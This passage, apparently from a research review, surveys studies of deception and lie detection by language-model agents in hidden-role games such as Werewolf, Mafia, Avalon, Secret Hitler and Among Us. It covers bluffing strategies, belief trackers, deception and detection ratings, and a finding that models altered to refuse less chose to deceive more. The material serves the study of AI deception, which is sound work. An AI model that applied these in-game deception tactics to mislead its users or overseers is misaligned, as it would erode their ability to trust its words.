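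The remedy therefore rescued a bluffer whose bluff had failed, but it would have more trouble rescuing the depth-0 column player. In this game a deceiver can profit without acting out of character, although Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver eventually has to. A row player who plays Bottom in every round of Game 1 looks exactly like an honest player in Game 2, and the column player sees no points that could reveal the difference. A werewolf who can imitate a villager perfectly would pass the check in the same way.

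Their second game has 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. A depth-0 receiver knows three types of sender: one who offers random amounts, one who wants to keep at least 10% and one who wants to keep at least half. Refusing can push the last two to offer more, but it has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts any offer from that type.

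A depth-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the other two types would be very unlikely to make, and then offers little. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, no series of low offers is evidence against the sender being random. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its minimum share.

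The checks forced the sender to vary its offers and be more generous, at least until continuing the disguise no longer benefited it. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

When deceived, the receiver earned an average of 0.1 per round, and the checks did not always improve on this. The best settings doubled it against the sender who wanted only 10%, but only the most lenient setting raised it against the sender who wanted half. Against that sender, stricter checks soon triggered the punishment, which reduced both players' earnings.

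The checks also raised many false alarms. The chance of wrongly ruling out a random sender was just under 0.5 at the most lenient setting and almost 1 at the strictest. When the sender was random, even lenient checks reduced the receiver's average reward from about 0.5 to 0.4. A village that used a similar rule to vote people out would eliminate many innocent players for behaving oddly.

### An arms race between liars and investigators

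When a victim reasons more deeply, the deceiver has a reason to do the same. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulates this in its Evolutionary Deception Game. The simulated societies contain agents with different levels of theory of mind, some of whom deceive while others investigate deception. The model assumes evolutionary pressure and lets agents learn from one another.

The simulation produced a cycle in which neither side won permanently, and investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them. This fits the row-and-column game, where it took a depth-2 column player to beat a depth-1 bluffer. Greater depth also affected deceivers and investigators differently, and the results depended on social learning and population size.

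Investigators may find that extra level difficult to reach. In experiments with people, *Leave a trace* (Teo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that suspects changed their behaviour to deceive, while detectives became less certain when judging suspects who might be deceptive. Teo and colleagues suggest that people are good at planning deception but struggle to reason about other people's deceptive plans, though they note that other explanations are possible.

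This kind of arms-race model uses a single scale of reasoning depth for both deceiving and detecting deception. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) makes a similar simplification in another evolutionary model. It acknowledges that the two abilities are probably not identical, though both likely depend on theory of mind.

Each step of the race can also make what players say and do less informative. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) models buyers who want to hide from sellers how much they like something. Buyers with recursive theory of mind acted in ways that revealed less about their preferences, and suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret those actions or ignore them. If both sides continue, the uninformed side may stop being fooled but still not learn what it needs to know.

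### Full reasoning on both sides in Mafia

The claim that the deeper player fools the shallower one concerns relative depth, so it gives no reason to expect either side to gain when a module adds one level of reasoning to both. If the module instead brings both players up to the same level, the side that started shallower should benefit more. ReCon's advantage shrank sharply once both sides used it, as one would expect if it helped mainly by making one side deeper than the other.

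Equilibrium is the limiting case, in which the players' reasoning about one another has no fixed stopping point. At equilibrium in Mafia without detectives, the citizens can do no better than eliminate players at random. They are not fooled, since they know exactly how likely each player is to be mafia, but they have no evidence to help them choose.

Which side is likely to win then depends on the number of mafiosi. In simulations of this optimal play, Braverman and colleagues found that the two sides were evenly matched when the mafia numbered about 0.643√R, where R is the total number of players. That is about 6 mafiosi among 100 players, but only about 640 among a million.

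The timing of votes also matters, because the citizens act only during the day while the mafia act both day and night. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if the citizens act in a fraction α of the rounds, an evenly matched mafia in a group of R players has about R^α members. With one day per night, α is 1/2, so a group of 1,000 would have about 32 mafia members. With two days per night, α is 2/3, and the mafia would need on the order of 100. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves the conjecture.

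### What one detective changes

A single detective changes the balance far more, mainly by identifying citizens rather than mafiosi. The detective is unlikely to live long enough to investigate more than about half of the mafia, and in a large game the other half would still be far too many for the citizens to beat by voting at random.

Braverman and colleagues' strategy for the citizens therefore has three stages:

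1. The detective investigates people at random and stays hidden, while everyone votes at random.
2. The detective privately sends a list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it, then asks the town to eliminate the detective. The death reveals the detective's role and so proves that the list is genuine.
3. The people on the list use secret ballots to choose someone outside it to eliminate. The other citizens abstain from the secret ballot but help carry out its decision.

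If several people claim to be the detective, the town eliminates all of them in turn, so a mafioso gains nothing by making a false claim.

Braverman and colleagues prove that, in large groups, a detective gives the citizens a real chance of winning as long as the mafia make up less than 1/49 of the players. In a town of a million, that is about 20,000 mafiosi. Without a detective, about 640 mafiosi are enough for an even match. With enough detectives, the citizens are almost certain to win even if the mafia make up just under half the town.

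Private messages keep the mafia from learning which citizens have been confirmed and killing them. Without private messages, the detective has to wait until the list of confirmed citizens includes more than half of the surviving players, then publish it so that they can outvote everyone else. Braverman and colleagues show that this works against a mafia of up to 1/72 of the group, but they guarantee only about a 1 in 108 chance of building such a list in time.

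With private messages, the citizens' chance of winning approaches certainty as the mafia's share of the group shrinks. But if messages are public, even a mafia of about √R members has a real chance of winning, because it may kill the detective before the list is ready.

In both versions, the citizens win by using information that the rules let them verify, without needing to judge whether someone sounds honest. Depth of reasoning matters mainly in designing a plan that still works when the mafia understand it.

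### Full reasoning on both sides in Avalon

Carminati and colleagues apply the same standard to hidden-role games in general. In their equilibrium, the majority commits to a strategy first, and the minority plays its best response with full knowledge of that strategy. If the minority had to commit first, the majority could agree on a long password to announce at the start. The minority wouldn't know it, so the announcements would immediately reveal everyone's team.

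They also measure how much hiding the teams can hurt the majority. In the worst case, a majority that would always win if everyone knew the teams can only guess who is on which team. With five players, two of them evil, it would win 1 game in 10. Hiding the teams hurts the majority far less in Avalon, because the missions produce evidence. Even without special roles, an ideal good team wins 30% of five-player games.

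Merlin is useful mainly for what he knows. When he doesn't know who either evil player is, the good side wins 28% of games, slightly less than with no Merlin, because the Assassin can still win by identifying him.

Private channels can also change how often each side wins. Carminati and colleagues give the example of a game in which one player is secretly an adversary and everyone picks 0 or 1 at the same time. The majority wins only if all the choices match. With five players, it wins 1 game in 16 if all messages are public and 1 in 6 if players can also talk in private.

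With private channels, the good players can use cryptography to imitate a trusted mediator, who collects everyone's information and tells each player what to do. This works as long as more than half of the players are honest. Imitating a mediator also makes the ideal strategy much easier to calculate when the evil players act as a single player. Carminati and colleagues therefore reduced five-player Avalon from about 10⁵⁶ positions to a manageable size and solved it exactly.

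When all messages are public, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Carminati and colleagues leave open whether it can even be solved in finite time.

### Which side would gain from greater depth

Which side would gain as real players approached equilibrium depends on how well both sides play now. In Avalon, perfect play on both sides would probably help the good team, because good won much less often in games between Wang and colleagues' 2023 ChatGPT agents than it would in ideal play.

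In Werewolf without a seer, better reasoning on both sides could hurt the village. Mittal's GPT-4.1 village won all 11 of its games that had no Jester, against two werewolves among ten players. Villagers voting at random would win only about 20% to 30% of such games, or somewhat more with the doctor's help. Mittal's villagers must have benefited from werewolves who were bad at acting like villagers. If both sides reasoned perfectly, most of that advantage would disappear.

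Smaller increases in depth of reasoning don't necessarily shift the advantage steadily toward one player. In Game 1, the informed row player won almost nothing by being honest, gained nearly 4 points a round when it learned to bluff, and lost 2 a round once the column player learned to expect the bluff.

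## Giving belief information to one side, the other or both

Most of the studies so far left out at least one cell of the four-cell comparison or ran only 20 or 30 games in it. In July 2026, Gao and colleagues ran all four, with 150 to 200 games of nine-player Werewolf in each. Every player used deepseek-chat, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The cells were meant to differ only in which players could see the output of a belief tracker.

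### How the tracker works

The tracker is a separate program that keeps a set of beliefs for each player. Each set contains the probability of every possible role for each of the other players, because one event can make several roles more likely. If Carol claims to be the seer, she becomes more likely to be either the real seer or a bluffing werewolf.

The program turns claims, votes, deaths and private discoveries into structured events. After each event it adds an amount Δ to the log-odds of a role:

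Δ = evidence weight × direction × source credibility

The weight depends on the kind of event, and the direction depends on whether the event counts for or against the role. Credibility is how much this observer trusts the source. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so pieces of evidence can be added and the probability still stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose Eve is a plain villager. Three of the other eight players are werewolves, so Dave starts with a probability of 0.375 and log-odds of −0.51. Carol then says that she is the seer and that Dave is a werewolf. With an invented weight of 1.5 and a direction of +1, the result depends on how much Eve trusts Carol:

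| Carol's credibility | Δ | Dave's log-odds afterwards | Dave's probability of being a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.45 |

The rule is a rough substitute for a Bayesian update. Gao and colleagues set the factors by hand and don't claim that the resulting probabilities are accurate. A full calculation would sometimes make Dave look more innocent when a likely werewolf accuses him, but the rule can't do this unless credibility can fall below zero.

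When an agent has access to the tracker, its prompt includes a summary, such as a list of the players most likely to be werewolves. The prompt describes the summary as a subjective signal and leaves the decision to the agent. GRAIL, by contrast, turned its beliefs into votes by a fixed rule. A werewolf's knowledge of its partners is locked, so public events can't change it.

### The four win rates

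The table shows how often the village won.

| | Werewolves without the tracker | Werewolves with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| **Village without the tracker** | 0.205 (200 games) | 0.313 (150 games) |
| **Village with the tracker** | 0.253 (150 games) | 0.390 (200 games) |

The tracker raised the village's win rate by 4.8 percentage points. When only the werewolves had it, their win rate fell by 10.8 points. The net shift is 18.5 points in the village's favour.

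The net shift is very unlikely to be luck. Gao and colleagues used the same 200 random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, for the games where neither side had the tracker and the games where both did, so they could compare the games in pairs. When both sides had the tracker, the village won 58 games it had lost without it and lost 21 it had won. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

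None of the earlier four-cell comparisons produced a net shift clearly different from zero. With ReCon, the good side lost most of its gain once the evil side had it too, whereas here the village did best when both sides had the tracker.

### Does the tracker hurt the werewolves?

Taken at face value, the results suggest that a village should want its enemies to have the tracker even more than it wants the tracker for itself. Gao and colleagues treat the one-sided results as exploratory, and the standard errors show why:

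| Who receives the tracker | Who already has it | Change in the village's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Nobody | +4.8 points | 4.6 |
| Village | Werewolves | +7.7 points | 5.1 |
| Werewolves | Nobody | +10.8 points | 4.7 |
| Werewolves | Village | +13.7 points | 5.0 |

The village's gain of 4.8 points when it alone had the tracker could easily be chance. It won 38 of 150 games in that condition and 47 of 150 when only the werewolves had the tracker. That 6-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the werewolves' access helped the village more than the village's own access did.

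The evidence is better for the simpler claim that werewolves did worse with the tracker than without it. The last two rows of the table compare entirely separate sets of games, and both show this drop. The drop averages about 12 points, with a standard error of about 3.4.

Repeating the both-sides condition weakens this only a little. Gao and colleagues ran it again with 32 games at a time instead of 4 to check whether a heavier system load would affect the results. The village won 30% of those 100 games, compared with 39% in the original run. The model produced no errors in either run, so the gap is probably mostly chance. Combining the two runs gives the village a 36% win rate when both sides have the tracker, and reduces the average harm to the werewolves to about 11 points. The repeat also suggests the true net shift may be smaller than 18.5 points.

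Still, Gao and colleagues did not plan the experiment around this average, and it comes from one model and one set of prompts. Confirming it would require a new experiment.

### What each side could learn

The information itself probably wasn't what hurt the werewolves, since the tracker mainly identifies werewolves, and they already knew who the others were. Gao and colleagues suggest that a version aimed at finding the seer, witch or hunter would suit them better.

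The tracker also doesn't track second-order beliefs, so the experiment tests the effect of giving deceivers a tool made for detectors, not one that helps them deceive.

The tracker didn't give the villagers much information either. Gao and colleagues recorded how well it separated werewolves from everyone else:

| Who had the tracker | Top suspect was a werewolf | Werewolves' average probability minus others' |
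|---|---|---|
| Village only | 49% | 0.04 |
| Werewolves only | 90% | 0.80 |
| Both | 69% | 0.36 |

The figures for both sides look good only because they include the werewolves' knowledge of their own partners. For villagers, the top suspect was a werewolf about half the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random pick. On average, the tracker gave real werewolves a probability only 4 points higher than it gave innocent players, so it would be unsurprising if its advice helped only a little.

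This makes the size of the werewolves' loss harder to explain. They do not seem to have taken the tracker's advice literally, which would usually have meant voting against their own partners and helping the village. When only the werewolves had the tracker, their actions matched its top suspect just 9% of the time. The top suspect was not a werewolf in 10% of cases, perhaps because no partner was left alive, so those cases alone could account for all the matches.

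### The prompt may matter more than the beliefs

For the agents without the tracker, Gao and colleagues kept the prompt they had designed around beliefs and removed only the beliefs. An agent whose instructions are built around information it doesn't have may play worse than one with a prompt written for normal play. If so, part of the gain from 20.5% to 39.0% could come from fixing an incomplete prompt.

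A list of suspects could also change an agent's behaviour even if the list were wrong. For example, it might make a villager more cautious, or make a werewolf talk about suspicion in a way that reveals its role. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the side with less to learn from the tracker seems to have been affected at least as much as the other.

Gao and colleagues propose two further conditions. In one, agents would receive the same kind of summary, but with the beliefs shuffled among the players. If the village still did better, accurate beliefs could not be the cause. In the other, agents would use a prompt that had never included beliefs, which would show whether the original baseline was too weak.

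### Agents rarely followed the advice

An agent's action matched the tracker's top suspect 37% of the time when only the village had the tracker, but only 21% when both sides had it. The 21% figure understates how often villagers followed the tracker, because it includes werewolves, who had good reason to ignore its advice.

Neither number measures how much the tracker influenced anyone. A villager may have voted for the top suspect anyway, or may have used the tracker to rule that suspect out and then voted for the second name on the list. Measuring influence would require knowing how often villagers without the tracker chose the same target.

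The witch's use of her poison is the clearest example of changed behaviour. She can use it once, and a wrong choice kills a member of her own team. The table compares the 200 games in which neither side had the tracker with the 200 in which both did.

| | Neither side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the witch used poison | 29 | 11 |
| Werewolves poisoned | 7 | 7 |
| Good players poisoned | 22 | 4 |

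With the tracker, the share of the witch's poisonings that hit a good player fell from 76% to 36% (p = 0.03). Without it, the witch did no better than chance. Five of the other eight players are good at the start of the game, so a random choice then would be wrong about 62% of the time.

The witch didn't poison more werewolves with the tracker than without it, but she held back more often when she would have poisoned the wrong player. Seeing that nobody stood out as a suspect may have been enough to stop her. If so, even weak beliefs would be useful, because they would show an agent how little it knew.

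Fewer poisoning mistakes can't explain most of the village's improvement, though. The village won 37 more games, but there were only 18 fewer wrong poisonings, so even if every avoided mistake had turned a defeat into a victory, 19 of the additional wins would still be unexplained.

### Trying to make agents follow the tracker

Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents more forcefully to follow the tracker, and compared it with a milder prompt over 80 games each. With the more forceful prompt, the share of actions that matched the top suspect rose only from 25% to 28%, and the village's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a difference well within chance.

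Gao and colleagues suggest that the beliefs were often spread too evenly across suspects to support a clear recommendation. If Bob has a 40% chance of being a werewolf and Dave has 38%, an order to vote for Bob implies more certainty than those numbers justify. They conclude that an agent should give the tracker more weight only when one suspect clearly stands out.

That advice is sensible, but this experiment barely tests it. The stronger prompt hardly changed what agents did. They didn't follow the instruction, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if they had. A rule that acts on beliefs directly, like GRAIL's, would be a better test.

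### Reasoning and memory in Secret Hitler

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) also found that modules can hurt deceivers, but it used different kinds of module and a different game, five-player Secret Hitler. Three players are liberals. The other two, a fascist and Hitler, are on the same side and know each other's roles.

Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If they are elected, the president draws three policy cards and secretly discards one, and the chancellor plays one of the remaining two. The liberals win by passing five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have passed.

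The deck starts with 11 fascist cards and 6 liberal ones, so the first president has a 24% chance of drawing three fascist cards. An honest liberal may therefore have to pass a fascist policy, and a fascist can claim to have had no choice.

In *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, a master's thesis completed in November 2025, Bauer added modules to Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. Chain-of-thought made the model reason before each action, and internal memory let it reread its earlier reflections and choices. The role prompt gave advice for the model's role, and the strategy guide module supplied relevant passages from a guide written by players. None of these modules requires the model to state role probabilities, so they support belief reasoning less directly than Gao and colleagues' tracker.

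The first row below gives the win rate with no module, and the others show the change in percentage points.

| Module | As liberal | As fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 55.2% | 87.6% |
| Chain-of-thought | −7.8 | −23.3 | −8.7 |
| Internal memory | −2.3 | +1.2 | +3.4 |
| Chain-of-thought and memory | +3.9 | −19.6 | −5.7 |
| Role prompt | −4.2 | −1.0 | −11.6 |
| Strategy guide | +2.6 | −20.6 | −0.9 |
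| All four | −6.4 | −10.8 | −7.2 |

Only memory helped on the fascist side, and its gains were small enough to be due to chance. Chain-of-thought hurt all three roles, and it hurt the fascist most even when the effect is measured in odds.

Bauer reports more than 100 games per version, but an agent is the fascist in only one game in five, so some of these results could rest on about 20 games. The version without modules must have played many more, since an 87.6% win rate as Hitler requires at least 89 games in that role. If the chain-of-thought agent played only 20 games as the fascist, its 23-point drop would be about two standard errors.

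A separate comparison of models, in which agents used chain-of-thought and memory by default, gives some further support for a real drop. Llama won 33.3% of its games as the fascist there, close to the 35.6% it won with the same two modules in this test. The liberal results differed more, at 41.3% and 50.7%, so the small gains and losses for liberals aren't reliable evidence of an effect.

### Why the fascist played worse

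Worse lying probably does not explain the fascist's losses. The agent used chain-of-thought only to choose actions, not to write messages. Also, the other four players were simple bots that based their choices on each player's reputation, which depended on actions such as passing a fascist policy. Although a language model wrote their messages, the agent had little chance of winning back their trust with a clever excuse.

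The problem must therefore have been mainly in the agent's moves. Bauer also measured these with a formula that scores which side is ahead, from −1 for the fascists to +1 for the liberals. The score depends on the policies passed, the cards left in the deck, the president's powers and what the liberals believe about the other players. Each move can then be rated as good or bad for the agent's side.

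The fascist's moves improved its side's position by an average of 0.024 without a module, but worsened it by 0.029 with chain-of-thought. The liberal's moves improved its side's position by 0.082 in both cases. This supports the view that chain-of-thought harmed the fascist in particular, although the scoring formula also penalises a fascist who passes a liberal policy to gain trust.

Bauer suggests that the model may have overthought its decisions, or that long reasoning crowded out useful information. Another possible cause is that training to be honest and cooperative conflicts with playing a fascist. These explanations don't account for why the strategy guide, which included no request for extra reasoning, lowered the fascist's win rate almost as much. Perhaps advice in a widely read guide suits games between people better than games against bots that observe only actions.

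### The modules did not improve detection

The liberals' results are little evidence that the modules made agents better at finding fascists. After each round, Bauer asked the agent to name every other player's role. The agent could answer "unknown", but this counted as wrong.

| Module | Roles identified correctly | Fascists identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 43.0% | 59.6% |
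| Internal memory | 38.8% | 54.3% |
| Chain-of-thought and memory | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Role prompt | 41.3% | 43.3% |
| Strategy guide | 41.2% | 52.6% |
| All four | 40.7% | 54.3% |

No module raised overall accuracy. Two of a liberal's four fellow players are also liberals, so an agent that always answered "liberal" would score 50%, higher than any version here. That agent would never find a fascist, so the second column is more informative. Chain-of-thought added only 2 points in that column.

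The combination of chain-of-thought and memory had the lowest overall accuracy but the highest liberal win rate. If that higher win rate was real, it came from something other than naming roles correctly.

Bauer's experiment put the module in a single seat, which resembles the two cells of a four-cell comparison where only one side has a module. The opponents were always bots, so the experiment didn't test what happens when liberals and fascists both have one. It also used Llama 3.3 70B, which is well behind the models of late 2026, and a stronger model might not be misled by its own reasoning in the same way.

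### Knowing more without playing better

*Synthergy* (Campbell and Forney, 2026), an undergraduate honors thesis, looked at the gap between what an agent knows and what it does. In the game of the same name, two secret factions, Harmony and Discord, talk, use special abilities and vote. Over 100 games, Campbell and Forney compared six types of agent, from one that acted at random to several with formal reasoning tools.

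One of these tools was a Bayesian belief network, which links uncertain facts so that evidence about one changes the probabilities of others. Another was a causal decision network, which also represents the consequences of possible actions. Campbell and Forney conclude that these tools improved the agents' knowledge, but that the agents also needed step-by-step prompting to use it to make good decisions.

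This would fit the Werewolf agents, which often acted on something other than the tracker's top suspect. It is harder to reconcile with the Secret Hitler results, where step-by-step prompting alone made play worse. The two could both be right if reasoning helps mainly when an agent has good information to reason about. *Synthergy* suggests that hypothesis, but its 100 games across six types of agent are too few to be much evidence for it.

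## Skill at lying and skill at detecting, measured separately

Bauer's liberals won most often with the modules that made them worst at naming roles, so a side's win rate can be a poor guide to how well it detects lies or how well the other side tells them. Suppose a village wins 30% of its games when copies of one model fill every seat, and still wins 30% when a newer model replaces them all. The new model may be no better at lying or detecting, or it may be much better at both, so that the gains cancel out. If the village's win rate instead falls to 20%, the werewolves may be lying better, the villagers may be reading them worse, or the werewolves may be choosing better victims at night.

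Early results did not separate skill at lying from skill at detecting lies. In Hoodwinked, a text game that Aidan O'Gara published in 2023, a killer tries to escape blame. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 killers got away more often than killers run by smaller models. Ahn and colleagues say stronger models gained mainly by talking more persuasively, not by acting differently. But whether a killer escapes also depends on how well the other players detect lies.

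Later researchers have tried to separate skill at lying from skill at detecting lies by labelling each statement, rating models separately in each role, having an outside judge read the transcripts, or simplifying the game until a single vote depends mostly on one skill.

### Labels on every statement

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, ran 100 games of Werewolf with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. After each public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive. Every other player records whether they think it was, along with a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A listener's running suspicion of the speaker is then

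new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × old suspicion.

If Eve's suspicion of Bob is 0.4 and she scores his next remark 0.9, it rises to 0.75.

The table compares listeners' judgements with the speakers' own labels.

| | Listener said deceptive | Listener said honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker said deceptive** | 702 | 526 |
| **Speaker said honest** | 213 | 270 |

Listeners flagged 57% of the deceptive statements, but also 44% of the honest ones. Their flags were right 77% of the time, but random flagging would have been right 72% of the time, because 72% of the judgements concerned deceptive statements. (The paper gives overall precision as 72%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The suspicion scores were also weak evidence. A randomly chosen deceptive statement had a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one only 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the role, compared with 50%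 for guessing.

The speakers' own labels are a questionable standard for judging which statements were deceptive. Villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves' 76%, partly because they counted hedging and withholding information as deception. A listener who rightly trusted a cautious villager could therefore be marked wrong. Suspecting the right player matters more in the game, and listeners did poorly at that too. Their average suspicion was 53% for werewolves, 48% for villagers and 61% for the doctor.

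WOLF's figures for lying measure how often werewolves tried to deceive, not how often anybody believed them. Even that rate is unclear, because the abstract gives 31% of turns and the table of roles gives 56 of 74 statements. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that listeners miss omissions but notice fabrications, yet in their results listeners flagged 58% of omissions and 40% of fabrications. They don't name the model that played. The method is good, but these numbers can't support strong conclusions.

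### Separate ratings for impostors and crewmates

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, compared 18 models over 2,054 games of a text version with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have. One rating, Deception Elo, changes when the model plays an impostor, and the other, Detection Elo, when it plays a crewmate. An impostor with rating Rᵢ, facing crewmates with average rating R_c, has an expected chance of winning of

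E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400)).

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is its expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500 has an expected chance of 64%, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the other models, but about the same Detection Elo as smaller and non-reasoning ones. Newer models also had higher Deception Elo, but Detection Elo showed no similar trend. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are getting better at deceiving but not at detecting deception.

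The rules could produce part of this pattern. An impostor is half of its team and a crewmate only a fifth. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, a model 100 points better than its peers at both skills adds 50 points to an impostor team but only 20 to a crew, so its Deception Elo will rise more than its detection rating. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted the two ratings against each other and noted that most reasoning models were above a line on which both rise equally, but models that had improved equally at both skills would be above that line too.

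Impostors can also win by lasting until the 50-step limit, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks. Finishing tasks accounted for most of the crew's wins in Ahn and colleagues' Minecraft games. A detection rating based on wins may therefore reflect little skill at detecting impostors.

### Asking players what they believe

Mirakhor's *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied the same game, Among Us, a year later and found nearly the opposite. The study tested 21 models in more than 8,700 games. The program records the beliefs players report before and after each discussion, which makes it possible to score how well crewmates identify impostors and how far impostors shift crewmates' suspicions.

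When different models played each other, crewmates' win-based ratings correlated strongly with their measured detection (0.81), but impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their measured deception (0.22). Impostors' ratings correlated more with survival (0.47), and an impostor can survive by hiding until time runs out. If the same holds for the earlier Among Us ratings, a high Deception Elo may mostly reflect a model's ability to survive.

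Among the open models, larger ones were better at detecting deception but no better at deceiving. The strongest closed models were also better at detection than cheaper models from the same companies, but the difference in deception was negligible.

Mirakhor's software helps models both lie and detect lies. After a kill, it gives the impostor an alibi and a choice of three cover stories, and it rejects remarks that would give the impostor away. With this checking in place, the share of impostors' remarks that contained a deceptive alibi rose from 18% to 55%. The software also tells listeners when a claim contradicts what they have seen. This help stops weak models from losing through silly mistakes, as intended, but it also removes much of the work of inventing a lie, so a strong model has less chance to show that it can invent a better one. The results are therefore good evidence that win-based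 ratings are misleading, but weaker evidence that larger models don't lie better.

### One liar, one witness and one voter

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single conversation. The game, Mini-Mafia, starts with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The mafioso always kills a villager on the first night, and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors each speak twice and then vote. The detective and the mafioso normally vote for each other, so the remaining villager decides the game.

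The mafioso has to deceive, the detective has to disclose what it knows, and the villager has to choose whom to believe. Costa and Vicente give each model a number for each skill (m, d and v) and model the mafia's chance of winning, p, as

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d).

If the mafioso and the detective are equally persuasive, p is 50%. If the detective is more persuasive by 0.8, p is 31% when v is 1 and 17% when v is 2. If the mafioso is more persuasive by the same amount, p is 69% and 83%, respectively. A villager with a high v therefore responds strongly to whoever is more persuasive, which helps only when that person is telling the truth.

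When Grok 3 Mini played both the villager and the mafioso, the town won 98 of 100 games with DeepSeek V3.1 as the detective. With Llama 3.1 8B as the detective, the town won 28, far fewer than if the villager had tossed a coin. Llama failed to reveal its role in 70% of all its games as the detective.

Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations of ten models. To test the formula, they fitted it to four-fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the results of the rest. Its squared error was 77% lower than if they had always predicted 50%. The next table averages the published results over five line-ups, each with a single model in the other two seats, so each win rate comes from 500 games.

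| Model | As mafioso | As villager | As detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

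Claude Sonnet 4 was the third-best liar and the worst detector. In one game, after the detective named the mafioso, it said it was leaning towards believing her, then voted against her.

These rankings depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente cut the standard prompt from about 800 words to about a dozen, the models' new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.5.

### When models choose whether to deceive

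*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets each player choose whether to be a liar, a role that the program assigns in most hidden-role games. Five players go through three missions, secretly choosing before each one whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors learn what everyone else chose, and score extra if they sabotage the mission without the cooperators accusing a defector. The same rules apply in ten settings, including a hospital, an insurance company and a fantasy quest. The design separately measures how willing a model is to deceive, how well it deceives, and how well it identifies other deceivers.

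Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude was still the most successful defector, winning nearly half the time when it defected, and Gemini was the most accurate accuser.

A correct accusation scores more when there are fewer defectors. With one defector among the four other players, a correct accusation scores 4, a false one −1.25, and accusing nobody 0.5. A random accusation would average about 0.06. The models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7 across all missions, though these include missions without defectors, where accusing nobody scores 1.

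Both top results come from the role the model chose least. Assuming Claude played all ten settings equally often, about 93% of its defections were in two of them. One was the fantasy quest, and the other was a criminal setting with the usual ethics reversed, where defecting apparently means siding with undercover police. Claude's high success rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would deceive in the hospital setting, where it never chose to. Similarly, Gemini's accusations come only from the fifth of missions in which it cooperated.

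Olson and colleagues also found that willingness can increase while skill falls. They tested models altered to refuse fewer requests, and the altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often than the originals but were worse at achieving their goals.

### Judges outside the game

Using the same outside judge for every game holds detection skill fixed while the liars vary. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of ten-player Mafia with two mafiosi. GPT-4-Turbo then read the daytime chat, with the roles removed, and named the two players it thought were mafia. It did the same for 28 games between people. Kao and colleagues took lower accuracy by the judge as a sign of better deception by the mafia.

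| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games: at least one mafioso found | Human games: at least one mafioso found |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guess | 37.8% | 40.3% |

Kao and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that language models deceive better than people do. They report no significance test, and even if all 198 transcripts were independent, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of about 7 points. The transcripts are not independent, because each game appears up to four times, once for each day. The gap also reverses on day 4, though with very few games.

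The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o agents wrote about 110 words per message and people wrote 6, so an average game had roughly 30,000 words with agents and 430 with people. Kao and colleagues argue that length didn't confuse the judge, because the judge did better when it saw more days of a game. But each new day also brings more votes and deaths, which could help the judge more than the extra text hurts. What the innocent players say matters too, because a mafioso who isn't an especially skilful liar is still easy to miss if eight wordy bystanders all sound the same.

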